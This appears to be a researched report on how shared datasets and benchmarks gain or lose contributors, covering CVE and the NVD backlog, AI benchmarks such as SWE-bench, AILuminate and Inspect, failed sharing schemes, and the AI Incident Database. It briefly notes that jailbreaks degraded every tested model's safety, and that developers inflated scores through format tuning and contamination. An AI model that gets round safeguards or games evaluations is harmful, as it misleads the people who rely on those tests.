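In Congress, Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would write CVE into law. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member, explained the proposal on the blog of the security company runZero (2026). The amendment would let money for CVE remain available until spent, rather than expire at the end of a financial year, and would allow foreign contributions. It would also replace the present board, which has 21 full members and governs itself, with one of at most 15. CISA's director would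 appoint the rotating members.

Beardsley liked much of this but worried that formal American control might drive other countries to set up their own numbering systems. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helps oversee CVE at CISA, welcomed the idea of recognising the programme in law. But she warned against writing the details into law, since the programme may need to bring AI experts into its leadership.

The House never voted on the amendment. It rejected the rule for debating the defence bill on 30 June 2026, according to runZero. It passed the bill in July, but Government Executive reports that the House Rules Committee had not selected the CVE amendment. The Senate's version did not mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, so supporters would have to add the provision late in the process or find another bill.

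### More records than analysts can handle

MITRE had left severity scores and lists of affected products out of CVE, and NIST later supplied them for free. NIST's National Vulnerability Database copies each CVE record within about an hour of publication, and analysts then add the scores and product lists. Many organisations use them to decide which flaws to fix first.

The analysts could not keep up. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* puts the backlog at 13,000 flaws in February 2024 and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. Contract and funding problems contributed to the backlog, along with the volume of flaws. The analysts are contractors, and according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, NIST had two years' notice that it needed a new contract but did not have one ready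 in time. The database lacked adequate staff until late November 2024. CISA had also stopped contributing money that year, and the NIST division in charge was slow to ask for more.

In April 2026 NIST gave up its goal of analysing every flaw. It said submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now focuses on the most dangerous flaws, and has moved most of the unprocessed ones from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, according to The Hacker News (2026). Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw.

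NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a numbering authority has already supplied one. This saves effort but removes a check on the authority's score. When the authority is the company that made the product, customers may have only that company's judgement of how bad the flaw is.

The number of new CVE records has kept rising. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports more than 67,000 in 2026 by mid-September, or about 1,800 a week, and notes that AI has added to the rise. CVE took more than two and a half years to name its first 4,350 flaws, which would take less than three weeks at the 2026 rate.

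Cerkovnik expects CVE to cope with the numbers. She is more concerned about whether organisations can tell which flaws need a fix within days and which can wait for the next major upgrade. As with yellow cards, a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more danger, because better tools can find old flaws that nobody had noticed.

On 23 September 2026 CISA published a plan to move CVE from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". The plan covers governance, participation, the programme's technical systems and the content of the records. The experts Starks interviewed mostly liked the aims but doubted parts of the plan. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but does not publish the results. Without those figures, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the records are improving.

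Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on identifiers for commercial software, objected that the plan would not fix the biggest problem. A large and growing share of new records do not identify the affected software in a form a computer can read. Suppose a company wants to check its 3,000 programs against 1,800 new records every week. If a program is listed as "Acme Mail Server" in a record and "AcmeMail 4" in the company's inventory, automatic matching may fail and a person has to look. CVE gave flaws common names, but companies also need common names for products, just as drug safety officers needed a single number for thalidomide's many brands.

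CISA and the board also have limited power to make contributors improve their records. Beardsley wrote that he was "desperate" for the board to have the authority to raise the data requirements. Stricter requirements would make records more useful, but the extra work might discourage smaller vendors from contributing.

NIST is considering how to rebuild its database. In August 2026 it asked for advice on whether current identifiers and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment, according to ANSI (2026). It also asked which steps AI could take over and which humans should still review, as TechInformed reported. The consultation closed on 13 October.

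### A clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds

If several AI companies scan the same popular program, they may all find the same flaw and report it to the same few maintainers. In 2026 the US government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate this work. It belongs to the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The executive order behind it calls for voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Inside Privacy, and one of its aims is to reduce duplicate scanning.

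The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the clearinghouse was already operating when officials announced it, and that providers of open-source software were taking part. The national cyber director promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

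Gold Eagle has a harder task than CVE had in 1999. MITRE's first donors handed over records of flaws that were mostly public already, so a leak would have done them little harm. Participants in a clearinghouse may have to share records of unfixed flaws to coordinate repairs, and an attacker who obtained those records could use them at once. Numbering authorities avoid much of this risk because they can reserve a number without telling MITRE what the flaw is. But Gold Eagle can't tell whether two companies have found the same flaw unless they reveal something about it.

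## How do open-source benchmarks get enough users to become standards?

A benchmark, like a CVE number, is useful because other people use it too. If a developer announces that its model solved 43% of the tasks in a new test, nobody can tell whether that is good until other models have taken the same test. So a new benchmark also has a cold start problem, and the contributors it needs are people who publish scores.

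The participation model treats the private return as fixed, but the publicity a developer gets from a benchmark score grows with the number of rival scores. Suppose testing a model costs its developer 10, and each rival score adds 0.5 to the value of the developer's own. The developer breaks even when 20 rivals have scores. If better software cuts the cost to 2, the developer breaks even with 4. Unlike the founders of the Yellow Card scheme, benchmark founders can also make the first contributions themselves. At that lower cost, a founder who tested five companies' models and published the results would give other developers enough reason to join.

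### A contest with a deadline

ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, began with pictures already on the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its builders typed nouns into image search engines, first in English and then in languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, then checked whether each picture matched the noun. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. When the organisers of the ImageNet contest checked 1,500 of its test pictures by hand, they found five mistakes.

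The yearly ImageNet contest started in 2010. It was modelled on an older contest, PASCAL VOC, but had 1,000 object categories instead of 20. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, then submitted labels for a separate test set. The organisers kept the correct labels private, released the results at the end and invited entrants to explain their methods at a workshop.

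The deadline overcame the cold start problem because entrants knew their scores would all be published together. Nobody had to publish first and hope that others would follow. More than fifty institutions took part in the first five years.

The table shows the winning error rates, from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). An error means the correct label was not among the program's five guesses.

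| Year | Winning error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, was the only entry that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and it beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly all entrants had switched to deep learning. After 2012, any winner could expect the whole field to notice, though few researchers could hope for as much credit as the AlexNet team received.

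A trained person gets about 5% of the pictures wrong. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when there was little improvement left to measure. By then, if 5 in 1,500 labels were still wrong, they could account for about one in seven of the winner's errors.

### One tool for many tests

Language models had plenty of tests, but running them was laborious. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares the process to a game of telephone, in which each team rewrites a benchmark for its own models and loses details. Those details can change both scores and rankings. The model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on a set of science questions with one style of prompt and 26.5%, about what guessing would give, with another. Three versions of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, ranked the same models in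 different orders.

The research group EleutherAI wrote a program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, that can run many benchmarks on many models. Like CVE's common list, it reduces the number of connections people have to build. Running 20 tests on 10 models could take as many as 200 separate connections, but with the harness, 30 are enough, one for each model and each test. Researchers can also state which version of the harness produced a score so that others can repeat the test. Biderman and colleagues call this a de facto reporting standard.

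When teams disagree about how to run a test, the harness first follows whatever the developers of large models agree on. Biderman and colleagues explain that these developers are hard to influence and that many do not let outsiders test the models they report on. Following the developers probably helped the harness spread, but it gives them a large say in how others grade their models.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the harness to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The company ran the tests itself, so hobbyists could get their models ranked at almost no cost. It evaluated more than 11,000 models from 2023 onwards, and *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports two million visitors in a year. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. A staff member, burtenshaw, recommended more specialised leaderboards, but one angry developer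 replied that there was now nowhere to compare home-made models with the rest.

### Tasks that programmers had already solved

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. It contains 2,294 reported problems from 12 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the fix that each project accepted. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. The project's automated tests then check the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that nothing else has broken. SWE-bench therefore took its problems, fixes and tests from existing records, much as Maury drew his first charts from old logbooks.

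*SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, included model scores. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. A low baseline helps a new benchmark because it leaves developers plenty of room to announce a record.

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Developers began to report their scores on it when they released new models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists it among the benchmarks that almost all leading developers report. When a score is that common, readers may suspect that a developer left it out because its model did badly. SWE-bench Verified kept this position until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it and urged others to do the same.

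ImageNet, the leaderboard and SWE-bench each combined several of these methods, so we can't tell from their histories how much each method contributed. But ImageNet's entrants had no tool that ran everything for them, and they still entered because winning mattered. Making a benchmark easy to run seems to help most when the score is worth publishing.

### Does a good safety score sell anything?

Developers publish far fewer scores on safety benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI checked seven well-known models against nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability scores but only 5 of the 63 possible scores on the other benchmarks. The comparison is a little unfair because the capability benchmarks on the list are already popular, and Stanford HAI notes that developers also run their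 own safety tests. Still, the gap is too wide for these two factors to explain all of it.

A company can use a coding score to choose a coding assistant. But a good safety score mostly shows that a product rarely does things the company never wanted, while a bad one can easily attract bad press. On some tests, it isn't clear whether a high score is good. Cybench measures hacking skill, so a high score suggests both that a model is capable and that it could be dangerous.

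MLCommons is a non-profit association best known for MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems run AI. It has also tried to create a safety benchmark that the whole industry would accept. This benchmark, AILuminate, tests how chatbots respond to dangerous or undesirable requests in 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on it. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists authors from NVIDIA, Meta, Google and Intel, as well as many academics and a member of the European Commission's AI Office. Bringing in competitors early had also worked for CVE.

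The official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts per language, according to MLCommons. Specialised language models judge the answers, and people check a small share of those judgements. The grade depends mainly on how a system compares with a reference built from two of the safest small open models. If the reference gives 240 bad answers, a system with between 120 and 360 is graded "Good", and one with fewer than 120 is graded "Very Good". "Excellent" requires fewer than 12, regardless of the reference's score. Because the grades are broad, companies avoid being ranked from best to worst.

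MLCommons graded models without waiting for companies to volunteer. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), it had already graded more than a dozen when AILuminate came out in December 2024. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a "Very Good" and GPT-4o a "Good".

Companies can opt out, however. The French version's results include grades for three systems and list three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, as having opted out. MLCommons says their providers either prohibit benchmarking or asked it to omit their results, but it doesn't say which reason applies to which company. MLCommons made all the scores anonymous for a demonstration version in Chinese because the test was unfinished. Anonymity protects companies from embarrassment, but it also means they get no credit for doing well.

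NVIDIA's staff helped to write AILuminate, and the company publicises its results on MLPerf, MLCommons' other benchmark. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises the fastest training time on every test in a 2026 round. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes another round in which NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each claimed top spots by stressing different figures. Since MLCommons runs both benchmarks, distrust of the organisation can't easily explain the difference in publicity. MLPerf had a head start, having begun in 2018, but the likelier reason is that good speed results help companies sell chips.

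A good safety grade also proves less than a good speed score. MLCommons warns that doing well means only that its test found no critical weakness. Stanford HAI reports that every model tested performed worse on safety when faced with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A sceptical buyer therefore has reason to discount a grade of "Very Good". Large customers could still make the grade matter by asking for it, as US government agencies did with CVE compatibility, because a company that opted out might then lose sales.

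### Many tests, few published scores

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, focused on making evaluations easy to run. It released a free program, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, officially launched that November with help from Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that users could now run even complicated tests, including Cybench, "with a single command".

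Volunteers did much of the work on the repository described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). In five-week programmes, a manager supervised five to ten engineers as they adapted tests from published papers. The volunteers gained training and experience whether or not anybody else contributed. The repository had more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

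Inspect also found influential users. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal by the maintainers, lists the British and American government institutes and METR, an independent evaluator, among the users. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months.

Inspect has largely solved the cold start problem for tests, but its contributors don't supply scores. Making Cybench easy to run, for example, did not make developers publish their scores. Anyone can run an evaluation and keep the result private, and sharing full results between organisations has its own difficulties.

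Success also brought more work, as it had at Mannheim. When volunteers add a test, they run it on leading models and check that the scores fall within 5% of the published ones. Often they don't, because the original researchers left out some setting, and someone has to work out which one. In 2025 the maintainers asked for funding to increase their staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3, but got enough for 1.2. They appealed for another $50,000, which donors provided.

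On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Contributors now host their own tests and submit a short file that says where to find them, as *About the Register* explains. MITRE had made a similar move when it let vendors number the flaws in their own products. The new arrangement makes contributing easier, but most quality checks now only inform users about a test instead of keeping it out. By November 2026 the project accepted changes to its existing code only from approved contributors, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

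### What popularity does to a test

Once a score brings publicity, developers have a reason to raise it by any means available. Biderman and colleagues report that some people trained their models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's question format, down to the characters separating the parts of a prompt. This raised the models' scores without improving the abilities the tests were supposed to measure.

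A model can also score high because the answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. SWE-bench is particularly exposed because its tasks and their solutions are on public websites that AI developers use for training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions, and Google's model gave details of one task from its ID alone. OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so it is hard to know how much contamination raised any model's score. OpenAI also competes on these scores, though it did report the problem in its own model.

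OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed also found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned. If all 82 were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

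OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks, some from private code, according to Tessl. It approached saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish good models from better ones, much faster than ImageNet did. On its 731 public tasks, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A model that scores 80.3% on such a benchmark must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass, so the broken tasks inflated scores as well as lowering them.

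### Hidden and refreshed tests

Benchmark organisers can make it harder for developers to tune their models to a test by keeping the questions or answers secret. ImageNet's organisers withheld the answers to their test pictures, and MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts while keeping another 12,000 hidden for the official test. Comparing a chatbot's results on the two sets also helps to reveal tuning. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 bad answers to the practice prompts and 120 to the hidden ones. If the two sets are equally hard, chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the developer has probably trained the chatbot on the practice prompts.

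Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to adopt, though. Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way to use private test sets without risking a leak, so Inspect Evals has difficulty getting results on them. Secrecy also hides mistakes. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks, whereas users of a private test have to trust its owner to look for them. And if a model runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the hidden questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them.

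Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from a leak, but it brings back part of the cold start problem. Scores on the new questions cannot be compared with scores on the old ones, so someone has to retest the earlier models. Hugging Face could do this when it moved its leaderboard to harder tests in 2024, because anyone could download the models it ranked. A benchmark for commercial models can retest only those that their developers still offer and allow others to test.

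## Which shared safety datasets failed or faded, and why?

ImageNet, the CVE list and NASA's pilot reports all lasted long enough for people to write their histories, but lessons drawn only from survivors may be wrong. Suppose 80% of founders seed their datasets, and seeding doesn't affect whether a dataset survives. About 80% of the surviving datasets will still have started with seed data, so anyone who studies only those could easily conclude that seeding works.

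The FAA's 1975 programme is one well-documented failure. Five other American efforts shrank, closed, or took far longer than their founders probably hoped.

### A protected service that lost its members

Congress enacted the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act on 18 December 2015. DOJ OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* describes it as a framework for voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators". An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that criminals use to control infected computers. The law shields companies from lawsuits over the indicators they share, which removes much of the legal risk that firms had given as a reason for not sharing.

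CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a service that passes indicators between its members' computers in real time. It grew at first. DHS OIG (2022), the internal auditor of CISA's parent department, reported that federal membership rose by more than 15% over 2019 and 2020 and non-federal membership by 13%.

Membership then fell from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest number since 2017, according to the auditor's 2024 report, quoted in The Record. Over the same two years, membership fell by 56% but the sharing of indicators fell by 93%, so the average member accounted for about a sixth as many indicators in 2022 as in 2020. Most of the drop in indicators came from one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that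 the number of federal indicators collected fell from 9.48 million to 413,834. The auditor also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supply data.

The law was in force throughout those two years, so legal protection was not enough to keep members. AIS members can receive indicators without sending any, so for them the service is an open dataset. The participation model suggests that the law lowered a firm's cost of reporting but left it above the firm's private return. For example, if the law cuts the cost from 10 to 4 and the private return is 2, the firm still loses 2 by reporting.

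The indicators were also not very useful. Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) reports that members did not always get the information they needed to deal with a threat. A company can't tell from an internet address alone who is behind it, or whether blocking it will also cut off customers. Auditors attributed the slow progress on quality partly to how few members shared indicators of their own. This is the cold start problem in reverse, since thin data gives members less reason to stay and every departure makes the data thinner. An archive helps little, because attackers change servers and old addresses soon lose their value.

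The volume of indicators later recovered, mostly because of one company, while ordinary members kept leaving. According to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the number of users was still 65% below its 2020 level. Oliver and colleagues showed how a few large contributors can get a collective effort going, but AIS shows the risk of relying on them, since it lost most of its data when one left and depended on another to regain volume.

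The law's future is now in doubt. It has lapsed twice, including during the government shutdown of 2025 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 extended it until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

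These lapses came years after the members left, so they can't have caused the original decline, but they may well make recovery harder. A company deciding whether to build sharing into its systems needs protection for as long as those systems will run, and Congress has lately provided it for only a few months at a time.

### A full database that nobody would pay for

The Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) had many records. HD Moore, a well-known security researcher, announced it at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2002. CIO's *Open-source vulnerabilities database shuts down* describes it as an independent store of information where researchers could compare notes without oversight from large software companies. The idea came from a conversation that included Rain Forest Puppy, one of the first people to announce flaws with reserved CVE numbers.

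The project then sat idle for about a year until two volunteers, Jake Kouns and Chris Sullo, took over its daily management. Jericho (2020), in *OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned*, recalls that they opened it to the public on 31 March 2004. Days later the news site Slashdot linked to it, and the traffic brought down the server after 18 minutes. The founders set up a non-profit foundation in April to keep the project going.

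OSVDB lasted another 12 years. It had collected more than 100,000 flaws by the time it closed in April 2016, according to Softpedia (2016), an average of over 20 a day. Seeding worked well because researchers and vendors were already announcing flaws publicly, so volunteers could copy the details into the database.

The volunteers who ran the Open Source Vulnerability Database lacked help and money, and several maintainers kept it running at great personal expense. They expected companies to pay for commercial use, and complained that some security firms were copying the data without a licence. Their closing statement, reproduced in Slashdot's *Open Source Vulnerability Database Shuts Down*, blamed the users: "The industry simply did not want to contribute and support such an effort."

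OSVDB faced a nearly pure case of free riding, which got worse as the database grew. Every new record made the database more attractive to copy and gave the volunteers more to maintain. OSVDB could have shut out users who didn't pay, much as PayNet shut out lenders that didn't share, but it would have had to give up much of the openness its founders wanted.

CVE also has free riders, but the US government funds it under a contract. That contract may be the main reason CVE survived and OSVDB did not, although CVE also had a head start and rival vendors on its board. The OSVDB maintainers' account is one-sided. Companies that already had CVE numbers and a commercial database may have felt little need for a third source. If so, they refused to pay partly because OSVDB was worth little to them.

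### Thirty-seven names for suspicious events

MITRE tried to repeat CVE's success for intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer or network and raise an alarm when something looks like an attack. Each product had its own names for its alarms. Members of the CVE board and others in the field wanted CVE to cover these alarms, and MITRE began a separate Common Intrusion Event List (CIEL).

A draft from March 2001 had 37 entries. MITRE tried it on its own alarms, converting them to CIEL names and removing duplicates, and cut the number of reported events by 15%. That was a promising start. But the board's discussion of the draft, summarised by Christey (2001), in *Editorial Board Meeting Summary*, turned up several problems:

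- One entry, CIEL22, covered every attack on a known software flaw. A product that recognised hundreds of such attacks would match a single entry, so the list was little use for comparing products.
- Vendors rarely explained how their products detected an event, and the method might be a trade secret. Outsiders therefore had trouble telling whether two alarms meant the same thing.
- Board members from companies that made these systems did not recognise the categories as ones they would have used.

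Many entries also required details that few users would know. A "ping", the simplest way for one computer to check that another is there, came under a general entry for a family of network messages, followed by a number for the type of message. The CVE Editorial Board's *Extracts from the Draft CIEL* (2001) correctly gives the type as 8. The meeting summary reverses the type and the code, giving them as 0 and 8, in a passage about how hard this was to look up.

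MITRE wrote a new version over the summer of 2001. When its staff matched alarms to this version, some alarms fitted two entries at once (Christey, 2001, *Editorial Board Teleconference Summary*). The team thought this would probably happen under any set of categories. They considered dropping categories and building each name from a combination of features, but the attacks of 11 September interrupted the work.

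In March 2001 MITRE planned a working group of vendors to improve the list. In September it said it would form the group shortly, and Martin and colleagues later gave the date as early 2002. In October 2002 MITRE was still evaluating prospective members, according to the CVE Editorial Board's *Editorial Board Teleconference Summary* (2002). MITRE's *Archive*, which lists its retired security projects, does not mention CIEL.

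CIEL never produced a finished list for contributors to use, so it didn't get far enough to run short of them. The main reason was probably that an event was hard to define, but the CVE backlog also left MITRE short of time. Christey, one of the two people developing CIEL, also edited CVE.

Common Event Expression, a later project for describing computer events, ran from 2007 to 2013 and ended when its government sponsor moved the funding elsewhere. But STIX, a structured language for describing threats that MITRE and the Department of Homeland Security developed in 2012, is still in use. It resembles the idea the CIEL team was considering in September 2001, since it lets people describe a threat by its features instead of looking for the one right number. It may have been possible to share events, just not as a numbered list.

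### A common name for each virus

In 2001 MITRE said that naming computer viruses was best left to the companies that fought them. Three years later those companies asked for help. Virus Bulletin's *Standardised malware naming for the new year* (2004) describes a letter in which Symantec, Microsoft, McAfee, Trend Micro and the Department of Homeland Security announced a plan to build on the success of CVE. The resulting Common Malware Enumeration (CME) opened in 2005 and gave each high-profile virus or other malicious program a single number, which vendors would add to their own names for it.

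CME appeared to start from a stronger position than CVE, with the largest vendors signed up, a government sponsor and MITRE's experience, but its reception was poor. eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005) reports that when CME's organisers presented it at a conference in Dublin that October, some analysts questioned whether it was worth having and objected to its dependence on big vendors.

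At first, customers could go from a vendor's page to the CME number but not from the number to the vendors' pages, as Schneier (2005) pointed out in *CME in Practice* on 6 December. CVE entries, by contrast, had included references from the start. MITRE added the missing links two weeks later, so their absence can't explain why the project ended.

MITRE retired CME in 2008. It said that since late 2006 attackers had moved from viruses that spread around the world to smaller, targeted attacks, so the public no longer needed common names to follow a big outbreak. That explanation is plausible, but it is also more flattering than saying the project failed. eWeek's *CME RIP* described the project as being in a "decrepit state".

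I would expect the names to have been worth less than CVE numbers even without the change in attacks.

An administrator needs a flaw's name to find the right patch, and the flaw may stay on the network for years. Antivirus software, by contrast, removes a virus whatever its name is, and the outbreak may be over within days. The dataset lacked users rather than contributors, since the companies with the data had already agreed to take part.

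### Hospital reports that stopped halfway

Hospitals have had strong legal protection for longer than AIS members have. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send reports of errors and near misses to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that analyses them and sends back advice. The reports are confidential, and with some exceptions lawyers can't use them in court. The law therefore reduces the legal risk of reporting and provides a neutral intermediary.

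Detailed rules took effect only in January 2009. The Network of Patient Safety Databases, the national database meant to combine the organisations' data, published its first figures in June 2019, almost 14 years after the law passed.

The US health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a Patient Safety Organization, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped them prevent further harm. That feedback benefits the hospital itself, which gets it whether or not a national database exists.

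After hospitals send their reports to a Patient Safety Organization, the organization chooses whether to pass the data to the national database. To do so, it first has to convert the reports into a common format. It gets little direct benefit from this work, because its hospitals mainly want advice about their own cases. National centres did similar work for the WHO's drug monitoring programme, but got access to the pooled reports in return. The American law protected data at both stages, but gave a clear reward only for sending reports from hospitals to the organizations.

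### Is legal protection enough?

The table compares these efforts with CVE and NASA's system.

| Dataset | Special legal protection | Existing records to start from | What a contributor got back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Yes | Federal agencies' indicators | Little that non-contributors didn't also get | Lost over half its members |
| OSVDB | No | Public reports of flaws | Little | Closed after 12 years |
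| CIEL | No | Alarms from existing products | Nothing yet | Never finished |
| CME | No | Vendors' own virus names | Links to their pages | Retired after 3 years |
| National patient safety database | Yes | Hospitals' reports | Little for the organisations that forward data | First figures after 14 years |
| CVE | No | Public reports and vendors' databases | Maps to CVE names | Became a standard |
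| NASA's pilot reports | Yes | None | Waiver of penalties | Over 2.3 million reports |

Some of the datasets that succeeded had legal protection, but so did some that disappointed. CVE kept growing even under a legal threat. In March 2001, a software company was threatening to sue MITRE over an entry that described a flaw in its product. The company blamed the flaw on administrators who had set the product up badly. Some board members worried that voting to accept an entry could make them liable.

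Protection seems to work when people can get it only by reporting, as was the case with the waiver for pilots in NASA's system. The 2015 law gave companies no such benefit. It only reduced the risk of being sued for sharing, which companies could already avoid by not sharing.

CVE had another advantage over CIEL because buyers could ask for CVE-compatible products, while CIEL gave them nothing similar to ask for. At the September 2001 meeting, several board members said their strongest reason for adopting CVE was forthcoming federal advice to prefer compatible products.

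### Seeding what is hard to define

Seeding helped OSVDB and CVE because software flaws are fairly stable. A flaw stays in a named program and version until somebody fixes it, and two people who find it can usually work out that they found the same one. Even so, CVE needed detailed counting rules, and its analysts struggled with the records that companies donated in bulk.

An intrusion event has no such fixed identity. One product may report a single port scan, in which an attacker tries many entrances to a computer, while another reports the same activity as five hundred separate connections. Adding a third vendor's alarms to the draft would have added a third way of dividing the same traffic. More seed data can't settle which division is right, so founders need rules for what counts as one item before they collect much. Maury didn't have this problem with his old logbooks because a wind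 direction at a given time and place needs hardly any interpretation.

### How little a handful of cases can prove

Even a striking contrast between a few successes and a few failures can come from luck. Suppose there are ten datasets, of which five survived and five used seeding. If seeding makes no difference, the chance that at least four of the five seeded datasets are among the survivors is

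(5 × 5 + 1) / 252 ≈ 10%.

There are 252 ways to choose five datasets from ten. If someone checks five ways of starting a dataset, each used by half the datasets and independent of the others, the chance that at least one looks this impressive by luck is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The real cases are weaker evidence because they also differ in size, period, subject and funding.

The explanations also come from people with a stake in them. Auditors stressed CISA's lack of outreach, a problem they could tell the agency to fix. OSVDB's volunteers blamed the industry, and MITRE blamed a change in attackers' habits. Each may be right, but nobody ran AIS with better outreach or OSVDB with a government contract to find out.

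These failures are also unusually well documented. The 2015 law required inspectors general to review how agencies carried it out, and the CVE board put its minutes online. A dataset that never attracted its first contributor would probably have left no such records, so this section likely omits the most common kind of failure.

Whether a dataset appears to have failed can also depend on when it is judged. In March 2001 only 4 of the CVE board's nearly 40 members voted regularly on new entries, and MITRE had 7,794 old submissions to process. Someone listing struggling datasets that month could reasonably have included CVE.

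## Why do AI incident databases still depend on news reports?

The AI Incident Database is a free public record of cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. It has so far stayed open, unlike OSVDB, the volunteer catalogue of software flaws that closed in 2016, and its growth sped up during 2026. Its founder, Sean McGregor, hoped that companies and governments would add their own cases, but eight years after work began, it still relies mostly on news articles and other public documents.

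### Starting from the newspapers

When McGregor began work on a new incident database in late 2018, several people were already keeping lists of AI failures in places such as Google Docs and GitHub. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) found these lists hard to search and each limited to one person's view of what had gone wrong. Some of the list-keepers sent cases to the new database, which had more than 1,000 reports before it opened to the public.

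A "report" in this database is a published document, usually a news article, and an incident is the event it describes. Incident 3, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, already had 18 reports in 2020. McGregor numbered the incidents, following the model of CVE, so that people can refer to the same event even when they disagree about what happened. He left them untitled at first, partly because the companies and non-profits behind the project would have struggled to agree on titles. Incidents now have titles, which often use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly".

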